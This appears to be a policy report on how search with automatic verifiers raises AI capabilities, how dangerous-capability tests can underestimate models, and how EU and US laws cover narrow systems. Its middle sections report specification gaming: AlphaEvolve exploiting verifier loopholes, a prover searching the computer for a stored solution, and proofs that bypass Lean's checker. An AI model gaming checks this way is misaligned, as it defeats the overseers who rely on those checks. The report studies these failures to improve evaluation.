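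Computer security shows some of the clearest gains. Many of AISI's tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The text acts as a verifier, since the solver either has it or doesn't. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular report that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

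A larger token limit also raises estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models succeeded 80% of the time on security tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they succeeded at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model that AISI tested completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours when the limit was below 30 million tokens.

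AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how the results change. It is also trying to find the smallest budget beyond which a model solves no new tasks. Other organisations do less of this. AISI notes that some publish their limits on tokens, time or spending, but that the practice is inconsistent, so readers can't always tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because it ran out of budget.

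Even these tests leave out much of what a verifier-driven system does. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness, with no verifier to guide the search and no training on the task. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

### A worked assessment

Circle packing is harmless and a program can score it, so it can show how the conclusion about a model depends on the test. Suppose a developer sets an alert threshold at a total radius of 2.4 for packing 26 circles, and requires stronger safeguards for any model that can reach at least 2.5. The numbers in this example are invented unless a source is named.

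1. The evaluator asks the model for one packing. The model's scores vary around an average of 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and follow a bell curve. This attempt scores 2.2, below both thresholds, and the developer concludes that the model needs no extra safeguards.
2. The evaluator then works out how likely that verdict was. A single attempt reaches 2.5 with a probability of about 0.4% and the alert threshold with a probability of about 2.3%. A test with one attempt would have missed even the alert threshold about 98% of the time.
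3. The evaluator next runs 1,000 attempts and has a verifier keep the best valid packing. If the attempts are independent, at least one reaches 2.5 with a probability of about 98%, and the verdict is reversed.
4. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.01, they are worth about 91 independent ones. The probability falls to about 30%, so the verdict could go either way.

The third step needs the verifier, because a packing picked at random from the 1,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of reaching the threshold.

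Each attempt in this example starts from nothing. Wang and colleagues ran the same task with a loop that builds on earlier programs, using a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The starting program scored 0.96. The best score averaged 1.10 across the runs after the model had written 512 new programs, and 2.13 after 307,200. If the threshold had been 2.0, a test that stopped at 512 programs would have put the model far below it, although the same model and loop passed it after 307,200.

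Writing so many programs can take little compute. With the faster of the two loops that Wang and colleagues compared, the small model produced 204,800 programs in 5.4 hours on four graphics cards.

### Whether safety margins already cover the difference

Some developers leave a margin in case their tests underestimate a model, as Google DeepMind does with its alert threshold. If search improves a model's performance by a small and predictable amount, that margin is enough, and nobody has to test the model in every possible search loop.

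On some tasks, the gain from more search is predictable. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate on its security tasks by about the same number of percentage points. *OEIS Open* found that the success rate there rose by about ten points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that pace, a ten-point margin is enough for a user who spends ten times as much as the evaluator, but not for one who spends a hundred times as much. The pace varies between tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of 25 points.

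A margin that was wide enough for last year's models may also be too narrow for this year's, because AISI found that newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones. For models released over the past year, the length of security task they could handle grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. This effect can't continue indefinitely on one set of tasks, because the best models eventually solve nearly all of them. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already close to that point on its longest narrow security tasks with the 2.5 million token limit.

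Evaluators can measure much of the difference. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five runs at each of 71 security tasks would cost roughly $3,600 at the average price, which is little for a company that trains leading models. A developer that tests with large budgets can leave a fairly small safety margin for users who spend somewhat more.

That approach is weakest against someone who retrains the model. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a model's success rate over many attempts neither predicts nor limits what it can do after further training. For example, an evaluator could have run 25,600 separate attempts at Yuksekgonul and colleagues' chip program and concluded that the model was far behind the best human programmers. About $500 of search and training put it ahead of them.

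Ordinary users can't retrain a company's chat assistant this way, but anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would therefore need to include such training in its tests, at least for dangerous tasks that a program can score.

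## Which dangerous tasks have an automatic verifier

A small open model could write more than 300,000 circle-packing programs because a computer scored each one automatically. The same search would have failed if every score had required a laboratory experiment. Search therefore adds most to an AI system's abilities on tasks where a program can distinguish good answers from bad ones, which is true of only some dangerous tasks.

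### What the method needs from a verifier

In a 2025 essay, Wei proposed "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
2. Checking one answer takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Computers can check many answers at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the answer.
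5. The check can rank answers, so a near miss scores better than nonsense.

In practice, a verifier-driven system needs a verifier that is fast, cheap and accurate, and that shows how close failed candidates came to succeeding. If each check takes one second, a single computer can check 100,000 candidates in about 28 hours. If each check takes a day, checking them one at a time would take about 274 years. Running 1,000 tests in parallel would cut this to 100 days, but at $100 per test, the 100,000 tests would still cost $10 million.

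An encryption key can be checked quickly and accurately, but a key with one wrong digit normally produces output as meaningless as a key with every digit wrong, so a search gets no sign that it is getting closer. If the key is 128 bits long, the search can only guess blindly among about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Every valid arrangement gives a size for the outer hexagon, so even a slight improvement can be measured.

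Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. His evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need new, deep insights, and some of those problems have good verifiers.

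Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics contest or a set of tests for a program. Such preparation does not help with every task. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

### How a small error rate spoils the results

Suppose a generator produces 100,000 candidates, of which 0.1%, or 100, are right. The verifier accepts all 100, but it also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, which is another 999. Only about 9% of the accepted candidates are right. If the verifier instead accepts 0.01% of the wrong candidates, or about ten, then 91% of the accepted candidates are right.

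In general, if a share *p* of the candidates is right and the verifier accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When right answers are rare, *f* has to be smaller than *p* for most of the accepted answers to be right. Adding a second check can make *f* small enough if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If each check lets through 1% of wrong answers, the two together let through 0.01%. Running the same check twice doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes both times.

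Rejecting a right answer is a less serious mistake for a verifier than accepting a wrong one. If a verifier rejects half of the right answers, the search takes about twice as long, but the share of accepted answers that are right doesn't fall as long as the verifier also accepts half as many wrong ones.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on whether the accepted answers can be tested further. If there is a slow but reliable test, the verifier reduces the number of tests needed for each right answer from about 1,000 to about 11. But someone who had to act on a single accepted answer without testing it would usually be wrong.

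The formula also treats *f* as fixed, which is too optimistic for a system like AlphaEvolve. Each round builds on the candidates that scored well in earlier rounds. If some of them scored well because of a mistake in the verifier, the next round will produce more candidates that benefit from the same mistake.

### Loopholes in the AlphaEvolve trial

Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's use of loopholes the "cheating phenomenon". A hypothetical example shows how completely a check at sample points can fail. Suppose a function must be positive between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it only at multiples of 1/10,000. The function cos(20,000π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between any two neighbouring points.

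They also report that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models. If a language model is the verifier for a task that ordinary code can't score, such as judging whether a plan is sensible, the search may likewise find answers that the model overrates.

A verifier can make no mistakes and still lead a search to useless results. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes moved toward stable but trivial solutions, and they had to design the scoring to avoid them. They could usually tell when this had happened because they were mathematicians examining a mathematical object. For some constructions, they could also check a formula for the size of a set against the sizes that the program actually produced.

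### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Lean almost never accepts an invalid proof, but the statement being proved may not express what the mathematician meant. In an October 2026 paper, Moalla and colleagues ran their h1 harness on 236 targets listed as open in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. The system settled eight of them and also produced short, valid disproofs of several statements that people had written incorrectly.

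One of these was the smooth four-dimensional version of the Poincaré conjecture, which says, roughly, that a smooth space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere must be that sphere. The Lean statement left out a standard condition, that any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Without it, the statement also covers spaces in which some points can't be separated this way, and some of those spaces are counterexamples. The disproof of the Lean statement was correct, but it has no bearing on the real conjecture.

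Moalla and colleagues name about ten faulty statements. One was meant to be about the smallest triangle formed by points in a set. The Lean version used signed area, which becomes negative when the corners are listed in the opposite order, and it let the same point serve as two corners. Another required a single number as the answer for every *N*, although the quantity depends on *N*. Some files let the prover fill in the answer as well as the proof, so it could choose an answer that made the problem a claim that something equals itself.

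In some runs, the prover also used Lean's ability to run code to search the computer for a stored solution instead of proving the theorem. Moalla and colleagues then stated in the instructions that there was none. They also had a separate program compare each submission with an untouched copy of the problem and reject any added assumptions. They discarded 35 proofs from another system, AxProverBase, that relied on a shortcut that bypasses Lean's core checker.

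People noticed the Poincaré error because a short disproof of a famous conjecture is suspicious. A mistake in an obscure statement could go unnoticed for much longer.

### How the risk areas compare

The risk areas in developers' thresholds and safety tests differ greatly in how well a program can check success. The ratings below are rough, and tasks within an area can differ.

| Area | What shows success | Time per check | Accuracy | Information from near misses |
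|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and development | Running time, prediction error | Seconds for a small program, weeks for a large training run | High for speed, lower for general usefulness | Good |
| Software security | Access to a system, a retrieved secret | Often seconds | High for a narrow goal | Good only if the task has checkpoints |
| Biology and chemistry | Laboratory measurements | Days or longer | High in the laboratory, uncertain in predictive models | Often good |
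| Persuasion | Changes in what people believe or do | Minutes to months | Low without many participants | Moderate |
| Long-range planning and deception | Distant outcomes, hidden intentions | Months, or never | Low | Poor |

### AI research and development

Much of the work of improving AI systems can be scored with a number, such as a program's running time or a model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. This is why AlphaEvolve could speed up Gemini's training code. A verifier for speed also has to check that the faster program still gives the right results, or the search may settle on programs that skip part of the work.

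Bigger ideas take more compute to check. If testing one new way to train a large model took 100,000 compute-hours, testing a thousand would take 100 million. Researchers can try an idea on a small model first, but an improvement there may disappear at a larger scale, so the small test is a fallible verifier. Researchers also have no program that scores whether a research question was worth asking.

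Narrow systems such as AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover reached the published milestones first in this area, but both started from general-purpose models.

### Software security

Success in computer security is often easy to observe, because an attacker either gains access to a system or doesn't. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's general-purpose model succeeded 73% of the time.

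AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Counting completed steps gives evaluators a graded score instead of only a pass or fail. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, in three of ten attempts.

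Those networks were poorly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per solution of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

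The models received one checkable goal, to obtain a particular administrator's credential, and had to work out everything else by experiment. AISI tested them with their safeguards disabled. The simulated network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The results are strong evidence of what these models can do in a simulated network, but weaker evidence of what they can do in a real one with a security team.

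A real attack also has goals that are harder to check, such as avoiding detection. Attackers can see that they have gained access but often can't tell whether anyone has noticed. AISI's earlier ranges didn't test this because they had no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A search can also make thousands of attempts on a copy of a program, but that many attempts on someone else's network would probably attract attention.

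General-purpose models were the first to complete AISI's simulated attacks, but the published comparisons include no specialised systems. Purpose-built systems reached an earlier milestone in finding and repairing flaws, in a contest that DARPA, a US defence research agency, concluded in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43 of them. A year earlier, entrants had found only 37%.

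The organisers had planted the flaws themselves, so they had an answer key of the sort Wei describes. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each donated over $1 million in model credits, so the teams could build specialised harnesses around general-purpose models, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaEvolve.

### Biology and chemistry

Laboratory tests are slow verifiers. Running many of them at once helps, though it doesn't shorten the wait for each round of results.

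Predictive models are much faster. They are trained on past measurements and estimate how a new design would behave, so a search can use one as a verifier. But they are usually least reliable for designs unlike those already measured, which a search for something new tends to produce.

Choosing the design with the highest score makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and a model's errors in scoring them are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest score then goes to the design the model overrates most, by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. A fallible model can still reduce the number of laboratory tests, as in the example where 11 tests replaced 1,000, but it can't eliminate the need for them.

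Specialised models such as AlphaFold reached the main milestones in prediction first, but general-purpose models were the first to do well on broad tests of scientific knowledge. In 2024, AISI first tested a model that outscored biology PhD holders on AISI's biology questions, which also cover experiment design and laboratory techniques. Models have since far surpassed that level, and their chemistry scores have been catching up.

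Those questions have known answers, so the test is easy to mark. A high score matters for thresholds about helping novices, because it shows that a model can supply knowledge specialists already have. It doesn't show that the model could design something new that works, since no answer key exists for that.

### Persuasion

A persuasive message succeeds by changing what people think or do, so people have to be part of the verifier. Researchers typically ask for people's opinions before and after a conversation. The answers are noisy, and a change of mind may not last.

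Detecting small differences in persuasiveness requires very large samples. If one message persuades 50% of people and another 52%, an experimenter needs roughly 10,000 people for each message to detect the difference reliably. Comparing 1,000 messages that closely would take about ten million people. A large online platform might reach that many in a day, but it would mostly be measuring clicks, and people click on things they don't believe. Another option is to train a model to predict people's reactions, but then the search can again exploit the predictor's errors.

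In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a narrow system built only for debating, made the first well-known attempt to beat an expert. It lost to a champion debater, who changed more of the audience's minds. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did better in online debates that Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025. It was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic personal information about the person it was debating. Those opponents were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could beat a professional.

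### Long-range planning and deception

A plan that takes a year gives one result a year, and circumstances may have changed before anyone can try again. Simulations can help if they have a clear goal. For example, AISI's designers knew the 32 steps of their simulation The Last Ones in advance, so they could measure partial progress. Someone trying to gain influence over a government has no such list, and may not know until much later whether an early step helped.

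Deception is hard to verify for another reason. A program can compare a statement with a fact the experimenter already knows, but a false statement may be an honest mistake. To tell a lie from a mistake, the verifier needs evidence of what the model was trying to make someone believe. A detector used as a training signal also rewards both honest answers and the lies it misses.

Games are an exception, because the rules determine who has won, and narrow systems succeeded at them before general-purpose systems did. In 2019 Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, which involves bluffing. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league for Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. Neither system could apply its skill outside its game. Outside games, researchers have no agreed milestone for deception or year-long planning that would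 show which kind of system reached it first.

### Verifiers also train general-purpose models

A program that can score answers can also provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Wei equates being able to verify solutions with being able to create a training environment, and predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. Companies already use such rewards to train general-purpose models in mathematics and programming, so a good verifier doesn't give specialised systems a lasting advantage.

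Recent progress in software security fits this prediction. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. However, better training with verifiers is only one possible cause, and neither set of tests includes hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

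An automatic verifier makes tests of general-purpose models more useful in security and the measurable parts of AI research, provided that evaluators allow enough search. It helps less in biology, where specialised models have learned from laboratory data that may be missing from a general-purpose model's training data. For persuasion and deception, the lack of a good verifier hinders evaluators as well as developers. A model may score low on a deception test because it can't deceive anyone, or because the test failed to detect the deception.

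If an evaluator builds an automatic test for a dangerous skill, others could also use it to train a model in that skill. This is a reason to keep the test private, or to measure the skill on a harmless substitute.

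## What current laws and company frameworks cover

A threshold assessment is required only if a law or the developer's own policy covers the AI system. Coverage under the main laws in Europe and the United States depends mostly on how much computing was used to train the model and how many kinds of task it can do. A narrow system can fall outside these laws on both counts and still be dangerous in the one task it does well.

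### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Act gives no test for generality, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one.

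Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, including computer code, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model that meets these criteria is still excluded if it lacks generality, and one that doesn't meet them is included if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

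The guidelines list several excluded models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the limit. One only transcribes speech, one only plays chess or video games, and one only models the weather or other physical systems. A model that writes and sings songs from text prompts is also excluded, even though it generates language.

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with the formula

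*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model learned from. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² operations, just below the limit. Another has only 600 million parameters but learned from 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the limit at 1.3 × 10²³. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability and chose it largely because developers can estimate it easily.

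Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. They must also run safety evaluations, but only for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can't designate a model it considers narrow, because this power covers only general-purpose models.

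People who modify someone else's model take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these thresholds.

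The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### State laws and a revoked federal order

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a "frontier model" must meet two conditions. Its training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, must have used more than 10²⁶ operations. It must also be a "foundation model", meaning that it was trained on a broad data set, that its developer designed it for "generality of output", and that people can adapt it to a wide range of tasks.

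All developers of frontier models must publish basic information about them and report serious incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. A university or small start-up that trained a frontier model would therefore not have to assess those risks.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, as well as any model made from one of these by *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments removed both the cost threshold and the rule on distillation. The text published by the New York State Senate now defines a foundation model the same way California's law does.

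The distillation rule could have mattered for narrow systems, because a small specialised model can gain skills from a large one at low cost. The EU's guidelines don't close this gap either, since developers may leave the larger model's training compute out of their count.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that began as Senate Bill 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law uses the same limit of 10²⁶ operations and is the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit. The text that the Illinois General Assembly published before the governor signed the bill repeats California's definition of a foundation model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

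President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the three state laws has a separate threshold for biology.

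| Rule | Training compute (operations) | Kind of model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose | More than 10²³ | Generates language, or images or video from text, and is not narrow | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | General-purpose only | In force |
| California | More than 10²⁶ | Foundation model | In force |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ | Foundation model | From January 2027 |
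| Illinois | More than 10²⁶ | Foundation model | From January 2027, many duties from 2028 |
| US executive order | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biology | Any, with the lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |

### A dedicated prover

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and was first trained on 300 billion tokens. If that training used each token once, the Commission's formula gives about 5 × 10²¹ operations, a small fraction of the EU's lower limit.

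AlphaProof's main reinforcement-learning phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 6.9 billion chip-seconds. Assuming each chip averaged 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be about 7 × 10²³ operations. Much of this went into searching for proofs rather than updating the network. When the European Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only computing that directly contributes to updates. When it decides whether a model has systemic risk, it also counts the computing used to generate private training data, including data the developer discarded. AlphaProof could therefore fall on either side of the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, but even the full total is well below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk.

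The guidelines would almost certainly exclude AlphaProof because it is too narrow. A network that can only write proofs is much like the excluded model that can only transcribe speech. AlphaProof's type of output wouldn't exclude it, because its Lean tactics are code and the guidelines count code as text. The EU's duties also apply only to models on the market, and Google DeepMind never released AlphaProof. However, a model used internally can count as on the market if it is essential to a service for others.

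The American state laws don't cover AlphaProof, which meets neither of their tests. Its training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and its developers did not design it for general output. The laws also wouldn't cover a prover trained from scratch with 10²⁷ operations, however good it became, because it would still not be a foundation model.

Whether California's law covers a theorem prover is less clear if a company makes it by giving a frontier model extra training. The law counts the computing used to train the original model as well as the extra training, so the prover would easily pass 10²⁶ operations. The company could argue that the law doesn't apply because it designed the prover for one kind of output. But reinforcement learning on mathematics tends to preserve a model's other skills, so a regulator could reply that the prover was still adaptable to many tasks.

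### A verifier loop around a general-purpose model

AlphaEvolve is a harder case because it uses Gemini, a general model. Google doesn't publish Gemini's training compute, but if it exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the EU's systemic-risk rules and the state laws cover Gemini. The EU duties still apply when Gemini is used inside AlphaEvolve, because the EU's guidelines extend them to cases where a developer builds its own model into a larger system.

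Running AlphaEvolve's search loop, even for a year, adds nothing to the compute that these laws count, because it leaves Gemini's weights unchanged. California requires a new transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, but arguably not for a new harness around an unchanged model.

Two other parts of California's law come closer to covering a system like AlphaEvolve. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, which could include using a model inside such a system. The law also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software", but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer would struggle to claim that exclusion for AlphaEvolve, because Gemini writes every change to the program.

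In the EU, whether an assessment of Gemini reveals what the model can do in a search loop depends on how evaluators test it. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic misusers could with the tools they would have. A developer that took this seriously would include some search in its tests.

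An outside company that builds a similar loop around Gemini has fewer duties. In New York, companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, the company may have duties for the finished system but not for the model, because it hasn't modified the model.

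Training the model during the search would rarely change this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues spent $500 on a run, enough to rent a high-end Nvidia H100 chip for 250 hours at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Under the Commission's assumptions about that chip's speed, this gives about 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The EU's lowest limit for modifications is about 75 times higher.

The gap is widest when the model inside the loop is small. By the Commission's formula, an 8-billion-parameter model, like the one Wang and colleagues used to pack circles, would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. No developer would have to assess the model's risks under the EU's compute presumption or the state laws, and nobody would have to assess the loop as a frontier model.

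### The protein model ESM3

Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that the EU's guidelines leave out the models that could make biological attacks most destructive. Qureshi and colleagues (2026) found two causes of this problem, one in the AI Act and one in the guidelines.

The Act is unclear about whether a model can be general if all its tasks concern proteins. One of its recitals (introductory passages that explain a law's purpose) suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should count as general if they learned from a large amount of data in a certain way. ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion. Another recital mentions AI that makes weapons easier to develop, and an annex on systemic risk lists biological sequences among the kinds of data to consider. But the recital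 that describes typical general-purpose models refers to text, audio, images and video.

Qureshi and colleagues read the guidelines as excluding ESM3 from the general-purpose category, because it produces protein sequences and structures rather than human language and resembles the excluded models of "physical systems". Only general-purpose models can have systemic risk, so the Commission can't act on the dangers mentioned in the annex unless it first decides that ESM3 is general-purpose.

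Hopkins offers two ways to read the current rules so that they include such models. The guidelines don't explicitly limit "language" to human language, so the Commission could declare that protein and DNA sequences qualify. Alternatively, it could use the exception for models that fail the test but can still do a wide range of tasks. ESM3, for example, does several protein tasks, and other programs can use its results.

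Her argument about language is the weaker one, because the Commission's reasons for choosing language suggest that it had human language in mind. The exception for general models is more promising because it doesn't depend on the type of output. But the Commission regards writing and singing songs in response to any prompt as a narrow set of tasks, and it could easily say the same of protein design.

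Sources disagree on ESM3's training compute. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to the smallest version, while Hopkins gives 10²⁴ for the largest. The Commission's formula supports Hopkins. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, so one pass through 771 billion tokens would need only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, and reaching the 10²³ limit would take about 15 passes. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would exceed that limit in one pass.

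If so, the version that anyone can download fails both parts of the Commission's test, and declaring protein sequences a language would bring in only the larger versions, which the developer already keeps behind a service with safety filters. The general-tasks exception has no minimum compute, so it could still cover the smallest version.

None of the American laws covers ESM3. Even the largest version used roughly a hundredth of the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a model trained on proteins is unlikely to count as one designed for general output. The revoked executive order would probably have required a report on the largest version, but probably not on the smallest.

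### What company frameworks add

California's law makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, tests its models against them and uses outside evaluators. But it only has to cover the company's frontier models. A company with a chat assistant trained with 10²⁷ operations and a protein model trained with 10²⁴ could legally leave the protein model out of its framework.

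Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works back from foreseeable harms. The company could apply this method to specialised models as easily as to general ones, but it wrote the framework for frontier models. AlphaEvolve puts an existing Gemini model in a new harness, so it does not necessarily trigger the early warning tests that precede a new model's release. The tests would apply only if Google DeepMind judged that the harness had raised Gemini's capabilities enough to undermine the earlier assessment.

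The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dealt with this situation more directly. Besides new frontier models, it covered agentic systems that substantially advanced the company's capabilities, including important ones that only staff could use. It also covered changes, such as releasing a model's weights, that made an earlier assessment out of date. OpenAI could have assessed a system like AlphaEvolve under these rules, but the company itself would have decided whether the advance was substantial.

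In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment when a model became notably more capable, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. An improved harness could therefore count toward a new assessment even if the model stayed the same, but a sudden gain might go unexamined for months. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

These frameworks apply only to each company's own systems, so they don't cover ESM3, Evo 2 or the many biological models that universities release. For those models, protection depends on the developers' precautions, such as ESM3's request filters and the omission of some viral genomes from Evo 2's training data.

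Filters can stop a dangerous request only while the model stays on the developer's computers. Leaving dangerous data out of training also protects downloadable models, until someone trains them on that data, as Lukosiute did with Evo 2.

### Defining scope by capability

One proposed remedy is to cover any model that can do certain dangerous things, however general it is and however much compute its training took. Qureshi and colleagues describe three ways for the EU to move in this direction:

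- The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under its existing powers. This is the quickest option, but it settles the status of only one model at a time.
- It could revise its guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for models that do many tasks within one field. It can do this without other institutions, but the guidelines aren't legally binding.
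- The EU could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose. This would close the gap most securely, but would take a long time.

They prefer to combine the first two. Hopkins also wants new guidance, because decisions about single models could be inconsistent and would miss any model that nobody brought to the Commission's attention.

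A capability-based rule is harder to apply than a compute limit because developers may not know whether it covers them until they have trained and tested the model. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute limit does well on the first two criteria, but a capability threshold does badly on all three without a good test. For biological design, such a test may require dangerous experiments.

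Critics also worry about the burden on research. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that academic work would keep its exemption. But an academic model can be as dangerous as a commercial one once anybody can download it. Halstead's literature reviews would reduce the burden on developers, though governments would have to pay for them and find experts to do them.

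### Lower compute limits for biology

A separate compute limit for biological models, like the one in the 2023 executive order, is much simpler to apply. Developers can calculate in advance whether they will exceed it, and most will not. It also avoids the argument about whether protein design counts as general.

The main objection, from Halstead, is that training compute is a poor guide to danger among biological tools. For example, if the Commission's formula is roughly right, a limit of 10²³ operations would cover the largest version of ESM3, which has safety filters, and miss the smallest, which anyone can download and modify. Lowering the limit to 10²¹ would cover both, but also many harmless models from small research groups.

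A limit for models trained "mainly" on biological data would also be easy to avoid. A developer could train one model on equal amounts of ordinary text and protein sequences, and the general limit of 10²⁶ might then apply instead. As agents become better at biology, such mixed models may become common for reasons unrelated to avoiding the law.

### Controlling access to models

Developers can keep a dangerous model on their own computers, check who is using it and refuse suspicious requests. Approved researchers could then continue to work with the model. The developer could also correct a mistake, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

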